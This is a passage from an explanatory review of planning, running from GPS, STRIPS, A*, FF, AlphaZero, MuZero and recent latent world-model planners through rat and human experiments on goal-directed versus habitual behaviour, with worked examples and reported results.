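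Richens and colleagues hope that people could use their procedure to check the plans of AI systems that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. The questioner must ask about each transition separately, and an environment with 1,000 states and ten actions would have ten million of them. The procedure also returns probabilities only for states that the questioner can already name. A supervisor who doesn't know which states matter would need another way to find out, such as studying the agent's internal workings.

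## What planning programs have shown

Theorems about successful agents leave open how an agent finds its plans. With a planning program, we can read the procedure, give it a new goal and see what else has to change. If one procedure can serve many goals, nothing else should have to change.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in logic. In GPS they separated the problem-solving procedure from the description of the task, so that the same procedure could work on many tasks. They modelled the procedure on people who thought aloud while solving logic problems, and who often chose a step because it would bring them closer to the goal.

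This procedure, means-ends analysis, has three steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces this difference.
3. If the action is possible now, apply it and start again. If it isn't, treat making it possible as a new problem, and solve that problem the same way.

Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, give the example of someone in Pittsburgh who wants to get to an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference between where she is and where she wants to be is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the best way to reduce it is to fly. She can't board a plane until she gets to the airport and buys a ticket, so these become new problems to solve.

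GPS solved puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but realistic problems had too many possible sequences of actions for it to search effectively. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, its subroutines had no information about the larger plan, so a subroutine working on a hopeless subproblem would keep creating more subproblems beneath it.

A programmer also had to decide which facts and actions to include. In one puzzle, the solver has to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The puzzle is easier if its description includes the carries between columns and whether each digit is odd or even, but GPS couldn't add these itself.

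### Describing what actions change

In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It combined a search like that of GPS with a theorem prover. An earlier planner by Cordell Green had treated all of planning as theorem proving, so it needed statements about what each action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. If a robot has 20 actions and each changes three of the 100 facts it tracks, these statements must cover 1,940 pairs of an action and a fact it doesn't affect.

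STRIPS avoids most of it by describing each action with three lists. For pushing a box from one place to another, they are:

- preconditions: the box and the robot are both at the old place
- delete list: the box is at the old place, the robot is at the old place
- add list: the box is at the new place, the robot is at the new place

The planner assumes that any fact not on an action's lists stays the same. This can fail for facts that follow from other facts. If the robot pushes one of two adjacent boxes away, the boxes are no longer adjacent, although the action's lists don't mention this. STRIPS therefore records which basic facts each derived fact depends on, and drops the derived fact when one of them changes.

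These lists are a simple causal model, since they specify what an intervention changes and imply that everything else stays the same. They don't include any goal, so the planner can use them for every goal we can state in terms of the same facts.

The weakness was again in the search. Planners that deal with one subgoal at a time can undo their own work. Suppose block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off, put B on C, and put A back on B, taking five moves when three would have been enough.

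### A* search

In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, who worked on the same robot, published a method called A* (pronounced "A star"). It keeps a list of places it could explore next. For each one it adds the distance travelled to get there to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, and it always explores the place with the lowest total.

Suppose a grower wants the shortest drive from her farm to the market. Roads lead from the farm to a chapel (5 km), a bridge (8 km) and a quarry (4 km). A river lies between the chapel and the market, and the road around it is 16 km long. Another road runs 5 km from the bridge to a mill, then 6 km to the market. She estimates the remaining distance from each place as the straight line to the market, which is 8 km from the chapel, 10 km from the bridge, 5 km from the mill and 16 km from the quarry.

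| Step | Explores | Places on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm | chapel 5 + 8 = 13, bridge 8 + 10 = 18, quarry 4 + 16 = 20 |
| 2 | Chapel | bridge 18, quarry 20, market 21 + 0 = 21 |
| 3 | Bridge | mill 13 + 5 = 18, quarry 20, market 21 |
| 4 | Mill | market 19 + 0 = 19, quarry 20 |
| 5 | Market | search ends with a route of 19 km |

The search continued after reaching the market at step 2 because the bridge had a lower total and might have led to a shorter route. At step 5, nothing on the list had a total below 19. No road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through the quarry had to be at least 20 km, and the search never explored it. Without the estimates, the search would have had to explore every place within 19 km of the farm. A driver who always headed for the place closest to the market would have gone by the chapel and driven 21 km.

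### Heuristics from dropped constraints

The straight line solves an easier problem, in which the grower doesn't have to stay on the roads. Dropping a constraint never rules out a plan, so the lowest-cost plan for the easier problem can't cost more than the lowest-cost plan for the real one. A program can therefore make its own heuristics by removing a constraint from the problem description, solving the easier problem, and using the cost of that solution as an estimate.

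For planning with lists of facts, the most successful simplification removes each action's delete list, which contains the facts the action makes false, so that actions only make facts true. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes this as letting a variable have several values at once, so a robot that goes from the office to the coffee shop ends up in both places.

In the earlier example, the robot that fetches coffee for Sam starts in the office. The real plan has four actions: go to the shop, pick up the coffee, go back, and deliver it. Without delete lists, the robot still counts as being in the office after it goes to the shop, so it can skip the return trip and the estimate is three actions.

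As with the grower's contractors, finding the shortest plan can be hard even when no action undoes another. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner called FF, short for Fast-Forward, that instead quickly finds any reasonable plan for the easier problem and counts its actions. The count may be too high, so FF can't guarantee the shortest real plan.

FF uses the easier problem in two other ways. It gives priority to actions that the easy plan could start with. It can also abandon a state if the easier problem has no solution from there, because then the real problem has none either, as *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains. From each state, FF searches one step ahead, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It moves there and repeats the process.

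HSP, an earlier planner by Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner, also ignored delete lists. Hoffmann and Nebel report that FF outperformed all the other fully automatic planners at the planning competition in 2000. The problems included delivering parcels, running a lift and playing the card game FreeCell. Entrants in this category received only a description of each problem's facts, actions and goal, so nobody could add hints about lifts or card games. According to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), planners that ignored delete lists solved far larger problems than earlier general planners could.

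These results are the best evidence from hand-written programs that one search procedure can work for many goals. They don't conflict with Bylander's proof that planning is hard in the worst case, because the organisers chose problems resembling tasks people face. But the organisers wrote complete and correct descriptions of those problems, and nothing in these events happened by chance.

### General-purpose search

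The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The process must be retargetable, meaning that someone can give it a different goal without rebuilding it, but it needn't solve every problem that has a short description. Because it is retargetable, it can also call itself on subproblems, as GPS did with the trip to the airport.

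Wentworth argues that efficient search needs heuristics, and that good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with little free time can plan a shopping trip, a meeting or a holiday by first looking for a gap in her calendar. This heuristic helps with all three because her lack of free time limits each of them.

The programs partly support him. The straight-line rule works for any destination, and its accuracy depends on how directly the roads run. FF uses the same method to make heuristics for every goal it accepts.

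But how well a heuristic works can also depend on the goal. If the coffee robot has to satisfy Sam and also end up holding coffee, the real plan has six actions, because it has to go back for more coffee after the delivery. The estimate that ignores delete lists is still three. In the same environment, the estimate has gone from three quarters of the true length to half of it, because delivering the coffee deletes a fact that the new goal needs. It also matters what the agent is trying to minimize. If the grower wanted to pay as little as possible in tolls, the straight-line distance to the market wouldn't help her.

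So the claim holds best for methods of generating heuristics. It holds less well for estimates that a program has learned while pursuing one goal, as game-playing programs show.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Good heuristics for the board game Go are hard to write by hand, and there are too many moves to examine them all to any depth. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of positions unevenly and spends most of its effort on promising moves. Each round has four steps:

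1. **Selection.** Start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest score.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a position that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the result from there. Early programs did this by playing random moves until the game ended.
4. **Backup.** Use the result to update the average of every move on the path.

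After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. A common score for the selection step, from the point of view of the player about to move, is

average result + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried this move there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose c is 1, and the search has tried move A six times with four wins and move B four times with two wins. A scores 0.67 + 0.62 = 1.29 and B scores 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26, so the search tries A. If A then loses, its score drops to 1.16 and B's rises to 1.27, so B is next.

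DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, replaced the random games with a neural network. For each position, the network estimates the result and gives each move a probability, which the search uses to choose where to look first. AlphaZero played against itself, and DeepMind trained the network on those games to predict both the result and the moves that the search had ranked highest. A better network improved the search, which then produced better training examples. Starting from only the rules, the same method produced very strong programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six, though it examined about a thousandth as many positions per second.

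DeepMind directly measured how much search adds when a program is choosing its move, using AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the program rated 5,185 with search. When the same network chose moves without searching, it rated 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search contributed to even the lower rating, because the network had learned from it during training.

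### MuZero's single-purpose model

AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns its own model instead. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play 57 Atari video games. In Go, its strength rose by more than 1,000 Elo points when DeepMind increased its search time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move. Search helped much less in the Atari games. The benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, and MuZero played well even when it chose moves from its network without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model might be less accurate in the Atari games.

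MuZero succeeded with a model that might not serve other goals. DeepMind trained the model to predict only the reward, the value of the position and which moves the search would rank highest, so it didn't have to keep details that don't affect these predictions.

Suppose we trained such a model for a grower who cares only about her own harvest, but whose water also runs off into her neighbour's field. Training would not require the model to keep track of that field. If she later wanted to keep the field dry, even a perfect search of the model might not find a way. The design is still attractive because, as Jin and colleagues showed, preparing for one known objective takes far less data.

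If AlphaZero's goal were changed to losing at chess, its network's outputs would be misleading, but the rules it searches with would still be correct. MuZero might also need a new model.

### Learned models that accept new goals

*LaLa-World* (2026) contrasts MuZero with more recent planners whose models predict only future states, not rewards. The user supplies the goal afterwards, usually as a picture of the desired result. *SAGE* (2026) lists several examples from 2025 and 2026, including DINO-WM, LeWM and V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 learns mainly from a large collection of videos before its designers adapt it to control robots.

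An encoder first converts the camera image into a list of numbers, and the model predicts how an action will change that list. The encoder converts the goal picture the same way. As *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) sets out, the planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_H that minimise

d(predicted list after H actions, list for the goal picture)

where d measures how far apart two lists are. A common way to search is the cross-entropy method. The planner samples a few hundred action sequences at random, keeps the best, samples new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. It carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again. This is cruder than A* or FF because it generates and tests whole plans. It can also favour plans whose results the model overestimates.

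With this design, a user changes the goal by supplying a different picture. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) notes that nobody has to train a new reward predictor for each goal. But a picture of a cup on a shelf can't specify that the robot should avoid spilling anything on the way.

Words are a more flexible way to specify a goal. The planner in *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares its predicted future with a written instruction. In simulation, it solved 87% of 288 tasks whose instructions and visual cues were new to it. Ten models that turn images and instructions directly into actions averaged 22%, even though the researchers had fine-tuned them.

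| Program | Goals it accepts | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS, FF | Facts that should be true | Stating the new facts |
| AlphaZero | Winning one game | Retraining the network, with the same rules |
| MuZero | A high score in one task | Retraining the network and possibly the model |
| DINO-WM, LeWM | A picture of the result | A new picture |
| Grounded World Model | An instruction in words | A new instruction |

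The measure of distance, which serves as the utility function and also guides the search, is a weak point in these planners. If reaching the goal requires first moving away from it, the planner can get stuck, like a driver who goes by straight-line distance to the market and stops at the chapel because every road from there leads away from the market. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports this failure on long tasks, along with accumulating prediction errors and exponential growth in the number of action sequences. It addresses these problems by planning at several timescales. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* keeps the encoder and the world model fixed and learns a better measure of the distance to the goal.

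Sometimes a planner fails because its model is wrong, even though its search works. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) separates search errors from model errors by running the same planner with the true simulator and with a model that a program inferred from experience and wrote as code. The paper reports success rates over 50 attempts each.

| Task | True simulator | Inferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 100% | 96% |
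| Reaching with a jointed arm | 100% | 72% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 96% | 22% |
| Moving a cube | 94% | 86% |

Two other systems succeeded at the reaching task only 8% and 6% of the time. In their models, the fingertip could move freely instead of being attached to an arm. The planner wasn't fully general either, because its settings differed between tasks, and for the cube it chose from a library of 400 ready-made action sequences.

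A model can also become inaccurate when conditions change. In *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), after each set of actions, the planner compares its prediction with what happened and adjusts the model before planning again. A single small adjustment each time was enough to improve success substantially.

### Does a causal graph help?

None of these learned models contains an explicit causal graph. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested whether adding one makes a planner safer. He randomly generated seven artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20, in which each variable depends on the earlier values of some of the others. The training data was a run of 10,000 steps in which an outside intervention set one variable about half the time.

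The planner then made 300 choices in each system. For each choice, it simulated six possible actions three steps ahead and rejected any that it predicted would push a "safety" variable past a limit. It chose the best remaining action for a "goal" variable, or did nothing if it had rejected all six. In the main test each action set one variable, and in a harder test each action set two at once, which never happened in training.

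Madapathi compared how often planners made unsafe choices, on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner that knows the true dynamics and 1 is the rate for a planner that predicts its actions will have no effect.

| Planner's model | 10 variables, sets one | 10 variables, sets two | 20 variables, sets one | 20 variables, sets two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph over the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
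| Best model without a causal graph | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal graph over learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the 10-variable systems with one-variable actions, this means planners made unsafe choices about 9% of the time with the true dynamics, 14% with the causal graph and 33% when they predicted no effects. The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, since the causal model was safer in only eight of 15 paired runs. With two-variable actions, it was safer than each rival in at least 13 of 15. We would expect a causal graph to help there, because the planner can combine what it learned about each variable separately.

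Even with the right graph, the planner performed much worse than one with the true dynamics. The learned graph was already exact in every 10-variable run. On the 20-variable systems, giving the planner the true graph improved the score only from 0.41 to 0.34. Most of the remaining errors came from estimating the strength of each influence from noisy data. The planner also left no safety margin for uncertainty.

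The causal graph made results worse when the model had to learn its own variables. For example, if an action set the third variable in the system, the model would set its own third variable, which could represent something else. This resembles the earlier difficulty of locating diamonds in a learned model.

The paper also withdraws its first version's claim of 36 times fewer unsafe choices than a Transformer, a common type of neural network. When Madapathi reran the experiment, he found that the causal model had learned a graph with no arrows at all. The first version had treated a score of eight wrong arrows as a sign of accuracy, but the true system had only eight arrows and the model had missed all of them. The original task also hadn't required a graph, because every action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly. Its unsafe values were outside the range in the training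 data, and with values inside that range, the Transformer's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

The new results come from one researcher's artificial systems, whose equations have the same form as his causal model. He acknowledges that this is the most favourable setting for the model.

### From games to open-ended settings

A game provides most of what a planner needs. The rules define the possible actions, the final position determines who won, and the program can restart any number of times. AlphaZero played millions of practice games. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that real environments may not offer an easy way to practice, a way to reset after a mistake, or an accurate simulator.

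Success in games shows that a planner can find good plans that no programmer thought of, and the competition results show that it can do so for many different goals. These results are weaker evidence about planning when nobody has defined the problem in advance. For example, a grower facing a drought could water, buy insurance, plant something else or sell the field, but a program that only compares watering with not watering will never suggest selling, however well it searches. GPS had the same limitation in 1957, and FF and AlphaZero have it too, since people wrote FF's action descriptions and AlphaZero's rules.

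Planners that take instructions in words and work from camera images need less preparation of this kind. Li and colleagues tested their planner in a realistic simulation on 14 tasks that required working out which object an instruction meant, and it completed all 70 trials. A planner assembled from separate parts around a large vision-language model did equally well, so the result doesn't show that such tasks need a learned world model. Li and colleagues also used their planner in real scenes without training it on those tasks. In both settings, however, it had a short instruction and a robot whose possible movements were known beforehand.

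Failures in simulators are often easier to interpret than failures in the real world. The planner that pushed the T-shaped block had a clear goal, a fixed set of movements and as many attempts as the researchers wanted. It still usually failed when it had to rely on an inferred model, and that model would probably be no more accurate in a real workshop.

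## Experiments on planning in animals and people

We can read a planning program's code, but with a rat or a person we have to find a situation in which planning and habit lead to different behaviour. The usual method is to let the subject learn what its actions lead to, and then change how much it values one of the results. If the subject changes its behaviour before trying the actions again, it must be using what it knew about their results. The grower who started watering in wet seasons as soon as water became free would pass this test, and the one who watered out of habit would fail.

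### Rats that learned without rewards

Many early twentieth-century psychologists thought animals learned only by connecting stimuli with responses. As *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) recounts, they liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard that links incoming sensations to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought rats learned something more like a map.

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. Until then, these rats took many more wrong turns than the rats that were always fed. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, they took about as few.

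Reinforcement alone doesn't easily explain such a sudden improvement. The rats were still taking many wrong turns on the run that ended in their first meal, so a process that strengthened whatever they had just done would have strengthened the mistakes too. They had apparently learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it until they found food, a pattern psychologists call latent learning.

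The experiment doesn't show how the rats used their knowledge. They might have searched a mental map for the shortest route, or they might have known which turnings were dead ends and stopped exploring them once there was food.

### Making a reward worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) ran a stricter test. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned pellets and others averse to the free ones, by injecting them with a nausea-inducing drug after they ate those pellets. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

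The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they earned by pressing the lever pressed it less. They couldn't have learned to press less from bad results, because no pellets came during the test. Nausea alone can't explain the difference either, because the other rats had been just as sick. The rats must have known which pellets the lever produced.

Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as before, even though they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. With enough practice, pressing had become a habit that didn't depend on its result.

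Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found another limit. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing at much the same rate when they were full, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. So the rats used a stored value for the food instead of working out its value from their present needs, and they had to taste the food in the new condition to update that value.

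Researchers have struggled to show that long training has the same effect on people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were sick of it. People who had practised for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people who had practised for three days didn't. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people's behaviour habitual. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) may have found part of the reason. They trained people to press particular keys for particular symbols and then changed some of the pairings. After long practice, people often pressed the old key if they had to respond very quickly, but with a little more time they could usually override this habit and press the right one.

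### The two-step task

Devaluation tests each subject only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which values change continually, so every trial is a small test.

On each trial, the participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, which pay money with different probabilities. The chances of reaching each screen from A or B stay fixed, but the chances of being paid drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

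Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by an unlikely transition, and wins money. If rewards only strengthen the choices that came before them, she becomes more likely to choose A again. If she plans, she raises her estimate of blue's value and favors B, which leads there more often. For example, if she thought the best option on each screen paid 50% of the time and now raises her estimate for blue to 60%, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

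| What happened on the last trial | Effect of reinforcement on repeating the first choice | Effect of planning on repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely screen, paid | More likely | More likely |
| Likely screen, not paid | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, paid | More likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, not paid | Less likely | More likely |

Seventeen adults each did 201 trials in a brain scanner. Their choices showed both patterns. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of them, and the reversal after unlikely transitions, which marks planning, was clear in ten. Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two methods to each person's choices. The median weight on planning was 39%, and the middle half of the participants ranged from 29% to 59%.

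The scans made it less clear that the brain has two separate systems. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected predictions that required a model as well as the errors that train habits. Many researchers had thought it tracked only those errors. The model-based predictions showed up more strongly in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might train habits, so that the brain can later repeat a planned action without planning it again. DeepMind did something similar when it trained AlphaZero's network on the moves that ranked highest in its search.

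A person could produce the planning pattern without thinking ahead when she chooses, for instance by updating the value of both symbols while resting after a reward. To check this, researchers scanned 20 people doing a version of the task in which the stages were marked by pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes, each of which produces recognisable brain activity. When people made choices that fitted planning, their brain activity at the moment of choice reflected the pictures they could expect to see next.

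Rats can also learn a version of the task. Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody reported in 2017 that their rats mostly showed the planning pattern, and that the pattern weakened when the researchers temporarily silenced part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation.

### Do the choices really reveal planning?

One problem with the original task is that planning earns participants little extra money. The best option on one screen can be at most 50 percentage points more likely to win than the best on the other, and the uncertain transitions reduce this difference to 20 points for the first choice (0.4 × 50). Daw and colleagues paid participants 20 pence per win, so choosing the better symbol first earned them at most 4 pence more on average, and usually less.

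*Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* draws on both the original task and a newer version that rewards planning more. In Held and colleagues' (2025) version, each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. A planner who discovers with one pair that the second planet now gives larger rewards will immediately choose the ship that flies there from the other pair, while a person who relies on reinforcement has to learn about each pair separately. Held and colleagues reasoned that planning would be more worthwhile when the pairs alternated often, because people would have more chances to transfer what they had learned.

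A second problem is that participants may misunderstand the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in an experiment that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither planning nor habit could explain. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a physical cause for each event. One version featured a musician on a magic carpet who played for genies. With the story, the average participant behaved almost like a pure planner. They also showed by simulation that a planner with a wrong model of the task can look like a mixture of planning and habit.

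The experiment with the magic carpet had only 24 participants. Luna, Vadillo and Luque repeated it with 59 students in *Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023). Better instructions strengthened planning, but rewards still had a direct effect. This effect was larger when each symbol stayed in the same place on the screen, which makes it easier to associate the symbol with a particular hand movement. We would expect this if the effect comes at least partly from habit, whereas a misunderstanding of the rules wouldn't obviously depend on where the symbols are.

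A third set of experiments tested what people do when no one explains the task's structure. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified version of the task with 80% and 20% transitions. After three sessions of 300 trials, only ten showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the other 57. In the next session, 21 of those 41 planned, compared with one of the 16 who got no explanation.

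Haste doesn't seem to have been the reason. In a slower version with forced pauses, only three of 20 people planned by the third session. People had also noticed the transitions. Even in the first session, they pressed the next key faster after a likely transition (399 milliseconds) than after an unlikely one (514 milliseconds). In the previous theorems' terms, their behaviour encoded part of a transition model, but their choices showed no sign that they used it to plan.

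Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested da Silva and Hare's suggestion that people might have been planning with a mistaken model. All three kinds of mistaken planner they tried fitted the choices worse than the standard models did. People could have had some other misconception, but it seems more likely that most began by repeating choices that had been rewarded. Researchers who want to study planning now often describe the task's structure to participants beforehand. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), for example, participants knew that the transitions were probabilistic before they did 500 trials with spaceships and aliens.

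The design can also produce a false sign of planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* examines how changes in the task alter what each method predicts. Suppose the pink screen pays 80% of the time throughout the task and the blue one 20%. A person with no model will learn to choose A most of the time because it usually gets her paid. A planner should repeat its choice after a likely transition with a reward or an unlikely one without. The person with no model will tend to do the same, because 80% of her choices of A end in one of these two ways, compared with 20% of her choices of B.

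### A shortcut between planning and habit

An agent can also adapt to new values without searching through a model step by step if it uses the successor representation, a stored prediction of where each starting point eventually leads. Suppose the left door of a building leads through a hall to a red box, and the right door leads through another hall to a blue box. A person who remembers only which door leads to which box can switch to the right door as soon as she hears that the blue box now holds more money, without imagining the halls.

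The shortcut fails if the halls change. Suppose someone takes her straight to the halls, and she finds that each now leads to the other box. A planner would combine this with what it knows about the doors. If she relies on her stored prediction instead, she will still expect the left door to lead to the red box.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used this difference to test people. Participants adapted to both kinds of change, but did better when the rewards had changed than when the connections had. The results suggest that people combine stored predictions with some recalculation.

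This matters for the claim that a planner can serve any objective, because a stored prediction usually assumes that the person will keep behaving as she did before. If a new goal requires her to turn round in the hall, she won't work that out by remembering which box she normally reaches. The standard test, which changes the value of a familiar result, is therefore easier to pass than one whose goal requires a new route.

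### Do people treat their choices as interventions?

To choose well, a planner also has to distinguish what its actions cause from what they merely indicate. *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman, 2009) tested whether people do this. In one scenario, 82 of 100 men who help with the housework are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 who don't. A friend wants to know whether to start doing chores to improve his health.

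Participants in one experiment advised a friend on whether to do housework for his health. Two groups saw the same statistics. One group read that housework is good exercise, and the other read that more conscientious men do more housework and also look after themselves better. Most of the first group recommended the chores, but only a minority of the second did. They treated the friend's decision as an intervention, which would leave his character unchanged.

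People don't always reason this way about themselves. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984) had students hold an arm in very cold water, then told them that how well a person tolerated the cold after exercise indicated their type of heart. They told some students that people with the healthier type tolerated the cold longer, and told others the reverse. When the students repeated the test after exercise, they tended to change how long they lasted in the direction that indicated a healthier heart, and most denied doing so on purpose. Changing how long they lasted couldn't give them a better heart, so this is the same mistake as giving up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

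Rats may also distinguish causing an event from observing it. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues (2006) taught rats that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if they had inferred that the light had come on. When they produced the tone by pressing a new lever, they looked for food less. Dominic Dwyer and colleagues (2009) questioned this interpretation, partly because a rat busy with a lever has less time to look for food.

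Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid the problem of misleading correlations. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that people learn much of what they know about causes by trying things. They also argue that people use incomplete and approximate models, which can be good enough to guide action.

### How people keep the search small

A person who plans eight moves with two options at each faces 2⁸, or 256, sequences, more than most people could keep track of. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Quentin Huys and colleagues (2012) studied how people reduce the number they consider.

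Participants learned their way around six states, each with two moves that won or lost a fixed amount of money. They then planned short series of moves to earn as much as possible. People tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it included a large loss. Someone who does this after the second of eight moves rules out all 64 sequences that begin with those two moves, which may include the best one. For example, losing 70 pence and then winning 140 is better than losing 20 and then winning 20.

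Participants kept cutting off these branches even when it cost them a lot of money, and a general dislike of losses didn't fully explain it. People with more symptoms of low mood (though not enough for a diagnosis) cut them off more often. A* also skips parts of the search, as when the grower never explored the quarry, but only parts that are guaranteed to contain nothing better. The participants had no such guarantee. In a later study (2015), Huys and colleagues found that people also broke long problems into shorter ones and reused sequences that had worked before.

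Experience can make the search deeper. Chess researchers have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead than weaker players or just recognise better moves. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game is simple enough to model, but its first four moves can be played in 1,413,720 ways.

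Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of a player scores each position based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, follows the most promising moves first, and drops moves that look much worse than the best. It also sometimes overlooks a pattern. They fitted the model to people's moves and checked it against their response times and eye movements. As players gained experience, the best-fitting model searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. They inferred search depth from the moves, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right, but the checks against response times and eye movements make it more believable.

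People can also simplify the problem before they search. Mark Ho and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, gave participants mazes containing several obstacles. Someone who is going around the left side doesn't need to think about an obstacle on the far right. The theory is that people choose the simplified representation *c* that maximises

U(plan made with *c*) − C(*c*)

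where U is how well the plan works in the real maze and C is the number of obstacles in the representation. Afterwards, participants said how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the theory predicted which ones they noticed better than several simpler explanations did.

But finding the ideal representation this way would be harder than solving the maze. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible representations, and the planner would have to make a plan with each and test it. Ho and colleagues say more about what people's representations achieve than about how people find them. Jason da Silva Castanheira, Nicholas Shea and Stephen Fleming (2025) offer a partial explanation in *How Attention Simplifies Mental Representations for Planning*. They found that people tend to take in obstacles that are close together, and simplify a maze more easily when the useful obstacles lie where attention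 naturally falls. People may therefore use a rule that takes little computation and works well in many mazes but misleads them in some.

### What short tasks can't show

People and some animals change their plans to suit new objectives without further trial and error, but experiments show this only for plans of a few steps, and habits often interfere. With so few steps, it can be hard to distinguish planning from following a good rule. In the two-step task, a simple rule that includes "switch if an unlikely screen gives a reward" produces the same pattern of choices as planning. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan warned in 2015 that animals with enough training could learn such rules as habits. This is a particular concern for rats, which need many sessions to learn the task.

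The objectives in these experiments are also similar. Experimenters make a food less appealing or move money between places. They rarely give someone many unrelated goals in an environment she knows well, which would be a closer test of whether she uses the same model and search for all of them. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players practised only winning, so we don't know whether the experts would look as far ahead if they were told to lose. We know from ordinary life that people can work towards odd goals for pay, as in the argument about paperclips, but we don't know how much of their planning skill carries over to those goals.

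Finally, the experimenter supplies the options, as programmers did for GPS, and usually explains which events matter. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' study, few participants planned when they had to work out for themselves which events mattered.

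## Planning inside trained neural networks and language models

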